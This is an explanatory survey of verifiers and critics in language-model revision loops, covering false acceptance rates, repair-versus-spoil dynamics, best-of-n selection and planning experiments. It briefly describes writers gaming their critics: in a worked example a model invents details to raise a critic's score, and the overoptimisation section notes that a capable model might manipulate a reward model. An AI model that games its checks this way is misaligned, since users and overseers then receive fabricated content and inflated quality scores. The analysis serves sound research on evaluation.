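# Verifiers and Critics in Language Model Pipelines: Objective Checks, Subjective Feedback and Whether Revision Loops Improve the Output

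## Verifiers, critics and the loop between them

Many systems built on language models pass the model's draft to a second component, which checks it or comments on it, and then have the model revise. The model that drafts and revises is the *writer*. The second component is a *verifier* if it returns pass or fail on a property with a fixed right answer, such as valid syntax, a correct sum or a word limit. It is a *critic* if it is itself a model and gives an opinion in words, often with a score, on matters like tone or persuasiveness, where no fixed right answer exists or none is available to it. In a *writer-critic loop*, the writer drafts, the critic comments and the writer revises, and these steps repeat until a stopping rule ends the loop.

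Whether the loop improves the text, and who can judge that, depends heavily on whether it contains a verifier or a critic. Real systems blur the distinction, as do the names that researchers and companies use.

### Three questions that tell them apart

Requirements differ in whether two competent checkers, given the same draft, would have to reach the same verdict. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a method for training models to follow instructions, uses a prompt that sorts requirements roughly this way. A script can check hard constraints, such as exactly 100 words or output in JSON, a strict text format that programs use to exchange data. Soft constraints, such as an emotional tone, need interpretation. *VerIF* (2025) sorts requirements by whether simple lexical rules, such as counting words or finding a keyword, are enough to check them.

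Whether a requirement has a fixed answer depends partly on how carefully someone wrote it. *VerIF* requires every word limit to specify whether it applies to the whole text or to one named section. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) is stricter. It does not classify "the introduction should have 60 words" as checkable by code, because someone first has to decide where the introduction ends.

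An exact check can also be hard to pass. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compares instructions that set the same requirement in different words, such as "exactly eight words" and "avoid any number of words other than eight". A model can follow one wording and fail the other, even though the task, the target and the checking program are the same.

The form of the feedback is a separate matter. A component can return one bit, a list of violations, a number or several paragraphs, and none of these forms belongs to one kind of property. A compiler's error message is prose about a matter of fact. "Warm: PASS" is one bit about a matter of taste. (LLM-Modulo, a planning framework that Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Position*, has both "hard" and "soft" critics, with feedback from a bare "try again" to a full list of faults.)

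Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, distinguish two designs by what ends the loop. Their Generator-Critic pattern stops when someone or something judges the draft good enough. Their Self-Heal Loop stops when an external check passes, such as a test suite or a program that confirms that data has the required fields. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, classed Generator-Critic as a loop. The May version moved it to short chains, on the grounds that deployed systems settle after one or two critiques. Huang and Zhou give no data for that claim, but the distinction between the two patterns doesn't depend on it. They also list test suites and calculators as possible sources of critique inside Generator-Critic, so the same test suite can belong to either pattern, depending on whether passing it ends the loop or only informs the next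 draft.

Nearly every loop has a cap on the number of rounds, but systems differ in what they do when they reach it. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) want the system to decline at that point and name the check that failed. In the sample code from Google's *Developer’s guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* (Saboo, 2025), the refinement loop runs for at most three rounds and then stops with whatever draft it has. A user who sees only the final text cannot tell whether it met the standard or the loop ran out of rounds.

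### One round on a fundraising email

Suppose a charity called Riverside Kitchen wants an email to its supporters. The task states that the oven has broken, a new one costs £900, and three gifts have arrived, of £250, £75 and £140. The email must be a valid JSON object with a subject, a body and a total. The body must stay under 120 words, and the total must equal the sum of the three gifts. The email must also sound warm and persuade people to give.

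The total has its own field so that the verifier can check it directly. In running prose, a program would first have to pick out the total from the other amounts, which is the same problem as with the 60-word introduction.

The first draft opens with "This message is to inform supporters that equipment replacement is required." It comes back with these reports:

| Requirement | Component | Report on the first draft |
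|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | Verifier (parser) | Pass |
| Body under 120 words | Verifier (word counter) | Fail: 134 words |
| Correct total | Verifier (addition) | Fail: field contains 455, gifts add up to 465 |
| Warm | Critic (model) | 2 out of 5. Reads like an invoice; no person appears in it |
| Persuasive | Critic (model) | 2 out of 5. The reader learns what the money buys only in the last line |

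The correction of 455 to 465 leaves the writer one possible repair. "Reads like an invoice" leaves thousands, and the writer has to guess which of them would raise the score. Its revision might be this:

```
{
  "subject": "Three gifts towards a new oven",
  "body": "Dear Sam, the oven at Riverside Kitchen died on Monday, and on Tuesday we served sixty people cold sandwiches. Since then three neighbours have sent £250, £75 and £140. That makes £465 towards a new one, which costs £900. Could you help with the rest? Even £25 brings it closer, and you are welcome to come and taste the first loaf. Ana, Riverside Kitchen",
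  "total": 465
}
```

The revised draft passes the parser, the word counter finds 64 words, and the total is correct. The critic raises both scores to 4 and praises the sandwiches. But the sandwiches, the sixty people and Monday were not in the task. The writer made them up because the critic's feedback called for human detail, and no check caught them because there was no rule against invented facts. Adding one would help, but comparing every claim in the body with the task requires understanding the claims, so a model would probably have to do the checking.

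The critic also has to guess at both warmth and persuasiveness, but for different reasons. There is no fixed answer to whether an email is warm, so a warmth score of 4 out of 5 is an opinion. Whether it persuades has an answer of a kind, which is the amount a given list of supporters will donate after reading it, but nothing inside the loop can observe that amount before the email goes out. A persuasiveness score of 4 out of 5 is therefore a forecast of other people's behaviour, though it looks the same as the warmth score.

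In symbols, let $x$ be the task, $y_t$ the draft after $t$ revisions and $f_t$ the feedback on that draft. With $W$ for the writer and $F$ for the component that supplies the feedback, the loop is

$$y_0 = W(x), \qquad f_t = F(x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = W(x, y_t, f_t).$$

The writer usually generates text with some randomness, so the same inputs can produce different drafts. A verifier's feedback contains a verdict $v_t \in \{0,1\}$ and may include a list of violations. The loop ends at the first $t$ for which $v_t = 1$. A critic's feedback contains comments and usually a score $s_t$, and the loop ends once $s_t$ reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$, that is, once $s_t \ge \tau$. In the example, the table is $f_0$ and the email about the oven is $y_1$.

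The fundraising email has to be warm and keep its body within 120 words. A revision that adds warmth can push it past the limit, so the verifier has to run again after every change. Afoud and Wu run the checks in code first, since they take almost no compute, and a model evaluates only the drafts that pass.

Some variants of the loop differ in where $f_t$ comes from. In *self-refinement* one model is both writer and critic and gets no outside information; Self-Refine, a method from 2023, is the best-known case. In *guided refinement* a source that knows the remaining faults tells the writer what they are. And whatever $F$ is, it has a *false acceptance rate*, the share of faulty outputs that it lets through:

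$$\alpha = P(F \text{ passes } y \mid y \text{ is faulty}).$$

A *sound verifier* never passes an output that breaks the rule it checks, so for that rule $\alpha = 0$.

### Cases in between

**Unit tests.** A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The comparison is exact, but it covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. A function that always returns 465 will pass a test on the three gifts. Afoud and Wu call any check written as ordinary program logic a *gate*. They note that a gate gives the same result every time but passes any error its rule does not cover. Their own system answers questions by looking things up, and one of its gates tests whether the answer occurs anywhere in the retrieved text, so a wrong name that occurs there will pass.

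Soundness is therefore always relative to a rule. The gate is sound for the rule "occurs in the text" but doesn't check "answers the question". Even so, gates accounted for eight of the nine corrections that Afoud and Wu observed in a pilot of 47 runs with a small model, though the runs covered only five different questions.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for scoring a draft, and a *checklist* is a rubric made of yes-or-no items. When a model applies a checklist, its output looks just like a verifier's. *RubricArmor* (2026) contains a prompt for a model named "Verifier", which receives one criterion and must return PASS or FAIL with a reason. The prompt doesn't restrict the criterion to matters of fact, so it could be "the email sounds warm" as easily as "the email names the total". The "Verifier" in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*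 (2026) issues a single PASS for four criteria together, including whether a tool's output has the required format and whether the result fits what the user wanted. This combines a factual check with an opinion, and someone who sees only the PASS can't separate them.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge such items by comparing their labels with human ones on 653 requirements from 141 instructions. Each requirement is labelled as met, partly met or not met. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 0.858, but people had labelled 555 of the requirements as met, so a program that always answered "met" would score 0.850. The gap was wider on macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.637, while the program would score about 0.31. The models were weakest on the partly met requirements, which they labelled as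 met more often than as partly met.

The verdicts also varied when Lee and colleagues put the same question to the same model five times, with the usual sampling randomness on. The answer changed at least once for 3% to 35% of the requirements, depending on the model. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures have probably improved. Some of the requirements don't need a model to check them, such as one that two sentences avoid the letter "e", which a single line of code can check.

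Better models will not remove disagreement that comes from the criteria themselves. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical answers, two physicians per case judged, yes or no, whether an answer met each narrow written criterion. Their agreement on balanced F1, where 1 is full agreement, was 0.756, compared with 0.728 among physicians who labelled a set of overlapping cases for the original English benchmark.

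Model graders can disagree in a more regular way. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese clinical benchmark, applied two graders to answers from 11 models, and GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than the other grader did for every model. This would be expected if one grader were stricter than the other. Choosing a threshold $\tau$ and setting $v = 1$ whenever $s \ge \tau$ turns any critic's score $s$ into a binary verdict $v$. The verdict contains less information than the score and is just as subjective, although it looks more like a measurement.

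Designers can make the judgement easier. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark and training method, uses deterministic code to check whatever requirements it can, such as the number of emoji. For the rest, it gives the model only the passage that the requirement concerns, so the model need not search a long document. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) splits a broad question about an agent's work into three narrower ones, about the specification, the output and signs of errors. Used alone, each question gave between 75.2% and 76.4% accuracy. Averaging the three gave 78.3%, a small gain that still left more than a fifth of the judgements wrong.

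A **reward model** is trained to predict a human rating or reaction as a single number. The ratings in its training data come from actual readers, but its score for a new draft is an estimate. For the fundraising email, it might return 0.62. Such scores are enough to rank two drafts or to stop a loop at a threshold, but they come without reasons, so the writer can't tell from them what to change.

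**Critics with tools.** A critic can also use tools to look things up. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), an agent works in a set of apps, and a critic receives a copy of the environment with instructions to read it but not change it. The critic checks the agent's work against the actual state of the apps, writes a critique in prose, and ends with a one-line verdict of correct or incorrect. If the verdict is "incorrect", it adds a better next step. For the fundraising email, such a critic could open the gift ledger and look for the sixty people. The tools return facts, but the model still judges which facts to look up and how much each one matters, so the false acceptance rate may be above zero.

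*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) uses exact rules to combine its critics' subjective votes. Two GPT-5 critics read the full record of a subtask, and each votes Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. One Malicious vote fails the subtask, and one Reject vote sends it back for revision. Concern votes send it back only if they make up more than half of the votes, so with two critics a single Concern is not enough.

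### Where the two words come from

The term *critic* was in use in machine learning long before language models existed. *Punish/Reward* (Widrow, Gupta and Maitra, 1973) described "learning with a critic", in which a simple adaptive circuit learned to play blackjack without being given the rules or the aim of the game. The procedure rewarded the circuit's decisions after a win and punished them after a loss, and the circuit's play came close to the best known strategy. This critic was closer to a verifier by the definitions above, because it returned a single bit recording whether the game was won or lost.

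In reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, the word then came to mean something that estimates value. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains the arrangement. An *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* scores them with a number. Because rewards often come late, the critic learns to predict the discounted sum of future rewards,

$$V_t = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_{t+i},$$

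where $r_{t+i}$ is the reward $i$ steps ahead and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Barto points out that feedback of this sort does not tell the learner what it should have done, and that the process behind it may have no access to a standard of correctness. A critic that writes prose tries to supply the missing direction. On matters like warmth it has no more of a standard than the older kind had.

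The term *verifier* moved the other way, from exact checks towards estimates. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used it for a trained model that estimates the probability that a solution to a school maths problem is correct. They drew 100 solutions for each training problem, labelled each one by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier on those labels, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct. At test time the system drew 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest score. This method, called *best-of-n*, involves no revision. With a smaller model, results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. A sound verifier would not accept wrong solutions, however many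 candidates it checked.

The version that worked best made a prediction after every token, the short unit of text a model writes in, and Cobbe and colleagues note that this is effectively a value function. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discounting, the prediction is Barto's $V_t$, so the 2021 verifier computes the same kind of quantity as the 1995 critic.

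Usage has not settled since. Afoud and Wu find "verification" applied to self-critique, confidence estimates and formal proof alike, and they reserve it for a check by a separate component that the writer cannot overrule. Saboo uses "critic" for the component that returns PASS when a database query is valid, and "iterative refinement" for the search for qualitative improvement. Anthropic's guide for developers calls its version of the loop "evaluator-optimizer". In Saboo's sample code, the loop ends when the critic passes the query. Whether a query is valid has a fixed answer, but the critic is a language model instructed to look for errors. Replacing it with a parser would make the check exact.

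## What theory predicts for each kind of feedback

How much a check helps depends a good deal on how often the writer is right without it. Four short calculations quantify this, first for verifiers and then for critics. The arithmetic is correct, but real loops break some of the assumptions.

### Repeated attempts with a sound verifier

Suppose each draft is right with probability $p$, and a sound verifier checks it and passes every right draft. One draft fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the loop succeeds with probability

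$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.3$ and five attempts, the loop has a $1-0.7^5$, or 83%, chance of returning a correct draft. In the other 17% of cases it returns nothing rather than a wrong draft. If the verifier also rejects some correct drafts, the loop needs more attempts to reach the same success rate.

Independence is the weak assumption, because tasks differ in difficulty, and a writer that has failed a task four times will probably fail it again. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives figures for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The model is right 87% of the time on the easy problems, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% of the time on the hard ones. It averages 56% per attempt, so the formula predicts 98% after five attempts. Applying the formula to each group separately gives 79%.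 Using an average $p$ always overstates the result when difficulty varies.

In a revision loop the writer sees the feedback, which changes $p$ from one attempt to the next. A message like "Field contains 455, gifts add up to 465" brings $p$ close to 1. A bare "fail" may leave $p$ unchanged, or lower it if the writer keeps repeating its first approach. So the formula describes plain retrying, and detailed feedback is worth producing only if it does better than that.

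### A check that passes some wrong drafts

Now let the check have a false acceptance rate of $\alpha=0.1$. Out of 1,000 drafts with $p=0.3$, the 300 right ones pass, and so do 70 of the 700 wrong ones. The share of accepted drafts that are right is 300 out of 370, or 81%. On a task so hard that $p=0.01$, the same check passes 10 right drafts and 99 wrong ones, and the share drops to 9%. In general,

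$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

| Share of drafts that are right | Accepted drafts that are right, $\alpha=0.1$ | Accepted drafts that are right, $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 98% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

A small error rate therefore ruins a check on hard tasks, which is where people most want one.

More attempts don't change how likely an accepted draft is to be right, because every attempt draws from the same mix of right and wrong drafts. Stroebl and colleagues tested this limit on programs that had passed HumanEval's unit tests by running them against a much larger, hidden set of tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

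Mixing easy and hard problems makes later acceptances less reliable here too. In their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of wrong programs pass the unit tests. The chance that the problem is hard is 42% before the first attempt, 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. A program accepted at the first attempt is therefore right 84% of the time, but one accepted at the third is right only 42% of the time. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should give up after two attempts, even ignoring compute. This supports a low cap on rounds, and declining to answer at the cap, as VReAct does.

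The formula assumes that $\alpha$ is the same for every task. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual marking and found more false positives on harder problems, so the bottom row of the table is probably too optimistic. The formula also assumes that every correct draft passes. False rejections are harmless only when the verifier is sound; here, if the check rejects half of the correct drafts, the 81% falls to 68%.

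### Revisions that repair and revisions that spoil

So far a right draft has been safe once it exists. But a writer told to improve a right answer may break it. Let each revision spoil a right answer with probability $b$ and repair a wrong one with probability $c$. If $a_t$ is the share of right answers after $t$ rounds, then

$$a_{t+1} = (1-b)\,a_t + c\,(1-a_t).$$

Accuracy stops moving when the answers spoiled equal the answers repaired, that is, when $ab=(1-a)c$, which gives

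$$a^{*} = \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If a writer gets 80 of 100 tasks right, with $b=0.1$ and $c=0.2$, the first round spoils 8 answers and repairs 4, which leaves 76 right. The next two rounds lower the score to about 73 and 71, and it keeps falling towards 67. A writer that starts at 40 with the same rates climbs towards 67, so the starting point doesn't affect where the loop ends up.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, using two rates that *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had defined. They estimated the rates from one round of self-correction and used them to predict the next several. Across eight models and eight datasets, the predicted curves were close to the measured ones over five rounds. But their set-up favoured the theory, because they asked the same question each round and showed the model only its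 latest answer, so late rounds were much like early ones.

Whether a single round helps is easier to settle, because it needs no assumption that the rates stay constant. Accuracy $a$ rises only if

$$c > \frac{a}{1-a}\,b.$$

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculates that for revision to raise accuracy, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the spoil rate at 75% accuracy and more than 19 times at 95%. Since the repair rate $c$ cannot exceed 1, any revision step that spoils more than about 5% of right answers will lower the accuracy of a writer at 95%. The same step could help a weaker writer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. Experiments on self-correction have recorded falls in accuracy.

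The rates at which models repair wrong answers and spoil right ones vary a lot with the set-up. Reitich gave one small model another's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve them again. With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 answers and spoiled 114, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tested newer models without outside feedback. They spoiled at most 2.1% of their right answers on SAT problems, which are logic puzzles whose solutions are simple to check, and up to 13.25% on two harder benchmarks. Even at 2.1%, a writer that starts at 95% accuracy would have to repair 40% of its wrong answers to break even.

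The repair rate also tends to drop as the easy mistakes run out, and the loop then settles below the predicted limit. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, and it kept repairing them for three rounds. Only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's errors were of this kind, and it stopped improving after one round. But in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), later rounds continued to repair wrong answers and spoiled few correct ones.

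A critic affects both $b$ and $c$. If the writer revises only the drafts that the critic rejects, $b$ is the chance that the critic rejects a correct draft times the chance that the revision breaks it, and $c$ is $1-\alpha$ times the chance that the writer fixes a wrong draft when asked to revise it. A sound verifier that passes every correct draft makes $b=0$, and accuracy tends to 100%. With such a verifier, if each revision succeeds with the same probability $p$ as the first draft, the formula reduces to $1-(1-p)^k$.

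### Picking the draft with the highest score

A critic often gives a score, and the simplest use of scores is best-of-n. Let a draft's score be $S=Q+Z$, where $Q$ is its true quality and $Z$ is noise. Assume $Q$ and $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and equal in variance. All values are in standard deviations of quality, with the average draft at zero.

The variances add, so the standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about $1.54\times1.41=2.2$ above average. Quality and noise have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that on average, and the true gain is 1.1. With unequal variances,

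$$E[Q \mid S=s] = s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

A perfect score would have gained 1.54. The noisy score still gives about 70% of that, but judged by the scores alone, the gain looks twice as large as it is.

Independent noise only shrinks the gain. Among drafts with equally lucky noise the better one scores higher, so choosing by score can't do worse on average than choosing at random. This holds for noise of any shape. (If the noise sometimes takes enormous values, a very large batch may be won by a mediocre draft with freak luck, and the gain shrinks back towards zero.)

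Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found something worse. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised against the imitations, by best-of-n and by training. As the imitation's score rose, the true score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n they fitted the true score by

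$$R = d\,(g-hd), \qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are constants for a given reward model and $d$ measures how far selection has moved the output away from the writer's ordinary drafts. The true score peaks at $d=g/2h$. The curve was fitted on batches of up to 1,000 drafts, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed noise can't produce that fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the reward model's failure on unusual texts. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, it will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They add that a capable model might actively manipulate the score, although they considered their own models too weak for that.

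So quality can fall only if the critic makes errors that the writer can repeat on purpose, such as rewarding a particular trick, which random noise doesn't allow. In the fundraising email, the critic's feedback called for human detail and then praised sandwiches that the writer had made up. If drafts differ only in how many details they invent, and each invented detail adds a point to the score but takes half a point off the real quality, the highest-scoring draft is the worst. In the normal model, quality falls as the score rises exactly when $\operatorname{Cov}(Q,Z) < -\operatorname{Var}(Q)$, that is, when the critic's errors favour bad drafts strongly enough to outweigh its tendency to score good drafts higher. A revision loop is probably more exposed to this than best-of-n, because the comments show the writer what earns a high score.

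### Errors that writer and critic share

A second checker helps less the more its errors overlap with the first checker's. In the hard task, where $p=0.01$, two checkers might each pass 10% of wrong drafts. If their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong drafts pass both, and half of the accepted drafts are right. If the second checker passes half of the wrong drafts that the first let through, 17% of accepted drafts are right. If both err on exactly the same drafts, the share is 9%, the same as with one checker.

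Panels of critics have the same problem. With ten drafts, averaging the scores of two critics with independent errors raises the true gain from 1.09 to 1.26. If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.6, an infinitely large panel reaches only 1.22.

The writer's and critic's errors are likely to overlap most in self-refinement, where a model that misread the task while drafting may misread it again while checking. The relevant false acceptance rate is therefore the critic's rate on this writer's faulty drafts, which may be well above its rate on other writers' drafts. It can also rise from round to round, because the faults that survive revision are the ones the critic missed.

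Using a different model as the critic helps less than one might hope, because different models can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A stronger critic makes fewer errors, but it may share a larger proportion of them with the writer.

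*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of judge, which it calls decision models, also made errors in the same places. Where the human raters disagreed with each other, two judges counted as wrong may both have agreed with some of the raters, and the data can't distinguish this from a shared blind spot. Either way, agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. Methods that estimate accuracy without an answer key often assume independent errors, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that they fail precisely when models share errors.

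### Is checking easier than producing?

Loops with a model as critic rest on the hope that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this hope into a quantity that can be measured. Let $J(W)$ be the average quality of the writer's drafts, and $J(W \mid F)$ the average quality of those that remain after the checker $F$ has filtered them. The *generation-verification gap* is

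$$\operatorname{gap}(W,F) = J(W \mid F) - J(W).$$

For right-or-wrong tasks, this restates the second result. With $p=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the filter raises accuracy from 30% to 81%, a gap of 51 points. With $p=0.01$ and the same $\alpha$, the gap is 8 points. The gap is positive whenever the checker passes right drafts more often than wrong ones.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from each of a range of models and had models score them. The gap grew with the size of the checking model and shrank with the size of the writing model, whose errors were harder to spot. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point for every model they tested, presumably because a model that doesn't know the answer can't recognise it either. (A critic that can look things up escapes this, because it has information that the writer lacked.)

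In complexity theory, solving sudoku in general is far harder than checking a solution. Yet when Song and colleagues tested models on small four-by-four puzzles, only the largest gained from checking their own work. Qwen-2 72B went from 9% to 26%, while the 7B version gained nothing. These models date from 2024, and current ones would surely do better, but the result shows that a particular model may be unable to check an answer even when checking is easy in theory. When the researchers repeatedly trained models on the models' own filtered answers, the gap closed within two or three rounds.

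The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), makes a broader claim. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at once.
4. The check tracks quality closely.
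5. Solutions can be ranked by how good they are, beyond a plain pass or fail.

The law is about training, so it applies to revision loops only by analogy. It is also more a rule of thumb than a law. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that these are easy to check. But he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks have trouble becoming popular, so the sample contains few cases that could count against the law.

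Wei gives counterexamples to the idea that checking is always easier than doing the task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a minute to propose and years to test. In the addition example, the verifier is useful even though it isn't easier than the task. The loop needs $\alpha=0$, and a program that redoes the whole addition meets that requirement because it makes no mistakes. Writing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance can also help.

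The broad pattern fits the theory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked sources of feedback from formal verifiers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. The improvement researchers have demonstrated roughly follows that order, though this may be partly because improvement is easiest to demonstrate where a formal verifier exists.

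### When there is no right answer to find

Taste does not meet the first of Wei's conditions. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* discusses the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view that checking is generally easier than producing. A commenter on the post gives the example of buying the fridge that is best by one's own long-term values. Complexity theorists believe some problems are hard even to check, but they can still state those problems exactly and describe a slow method that would solve them. Nobody can do that for the fridge, so theorems about checking and solving don't apply to it.

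The formulas above have the same difficulty with a warm email, because each needs a $p$ or a $Q$, and neither is defined until somebody decides whose reaction counts. Suppose the critic reproduces one reader's taste perfectly, and a second reader's taste has a correlation of 0.3 with the first's. Picking the best of ten emails then gains 1.54 standard deviations on average for the first reader and 0.46 for the second. If their tastes are opposed, the second reader does worse on average than with a random draft. More careful scoring would not help the second reader, because the critic already scores the first reader's taste without error.

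A model critic may well be that first reader. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine models, in which revision improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original, and made the text more like the revising model's own writing. A critic with the same preferences would score that as progress. Some readers might agree, but in one essay experiment the scores and the human ratings diverged.

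The charity could define $Q$ as the average rating its supporters would give. The critic's score is then an estimate of $Q$, subject to all the errors described above. To measure how far off the score is, the charity would have to ask some supporters for their ratings.

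## Experiments with exact verifiers

A program can check a plan exactly by carrying out its steps in order and testing whether each is legal and whether the last reaches the goal. Planning was therefore a natural place to try a loop with a sound verifier. Researchers at Arizona State University ran many of the early experiments, with models that are now several generations old. In 2026 another group applied exact verifiers to ordinary prose.

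### Plans that a program can check

The LLM-Modulo framework of Kambhampati and colleagues is based on their view that language models cannot plan by themselves but are good at guessing. The model proposes a plan, and "hard" critics, which are sound verifiers, test it. "Soft" critics, which may be language models, can comment on its style or on how well it fits a user's preferences. The loop can return a plan only once every hard critic has accepted it, so the hard critics alone guarantee that returned plans are correct. They don't guarantee that the loop will find a plan, because that depends on the model proposing a correct one.

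Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, print one cycle from a travel-planning benchmark. The user wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400, and the prompt lists the available flights, restaurants and rooms. GPT-4o-mini returns a plan in JSON. A format check comes first, and then the rule checks find two faults: the chosen room requires a longer stay, and the breakfast on day 3 is not in the data. A controller puts both faults into one message and sends it back with the original request and the faulty plan. The cycle repeats until every check passes, up to ten times. (The room is called "Cozy Brooklyn Room". No check objected to finding it in Myrtle Beach, presumably because the benchmark's data list it there.)

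The best-known results for the framework come from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, a standard plan checker. In Blocks World, where the model has to stack coloured blocks in a given order, GPT-4 solved 34% of problems in a single attempt and 82% with feedback. In logistics, where it has to move packages by truck and plane, it solved 14% in a single attempt and 70% with feedback. In Mystery Blocks World, which is Blocks World with misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up", it solved 4% in a single attempt and about 10% with feedback.

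Setting 34% beside 82% is misleading, though, because Valmeekam and colleagues ran the loop only on problems that GPT-4 had already failed, 50 from each domain. The 82% is therefore a repair rate. If those 50 were typical failures, the loop would have solved

$$0.34 + 0.66 \times 0.82 = 0.88$$

of all Blocks World problems, and by the same sum 74% in logistics and 14% in Mystery Blocks World. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) ran the loop with VAL on 100 Blocks World problems and got 88%. The low Mystery figure has nothing to do with the verifier, since changing the names makes no difference to VAL. GPT-4 rarely proposed a plan that was close to working.

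On travel planning, the gains were large but the final scores stayed low. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) raised the share of 180 requests that GPT-4-Turbo solved from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from zero to 5%. Each group of checks achieved less on its own with GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the format checks gave 1.1%, the user's hard constraints 1.6% and the commonsense rules 2.8%. The commonsense rules, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant twice, served as soft critics, but they were also code with fixed answers.

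The larger evaluation by Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues added newer models and three more scheduling tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 4% to 25% on travel planning, and GPT-4o went from 3% to 40% on trips through several cities. In each case the verifiers were the benchmark's own scoring code, so the loop could not output a plan that the benchmark would mark as wrong. Outside a benchmark, somebody has to write those checks, and even published ones can be faulty. The original scoring code for calendar scheduling accepted only one meeting time per problem, although some problems had several valid ones, and the researchers had to correct it. Another task is to meet as many friends as possible, but the only check on content is whether each meeting is feasible, so a plan to meet just one friend would pass.

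The claim that language models can't plan no longer holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, while the strongest conventional planner solved 234 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Disguising the names in the tasks still lowers the scores, but Gemini 3.1 Pro remains competitive with the conventional planners. The older experiments are still useful for what they show about the revision loop.

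### Explanation or retry?

A loop with a sound verifier gives the writer more attempts and sometimes information about what went wrong. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tried to separate the effects of these in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains: the two versions of Blocks World, the Game of 24 (combine four numbers to make 24) and graph colouring (colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match).

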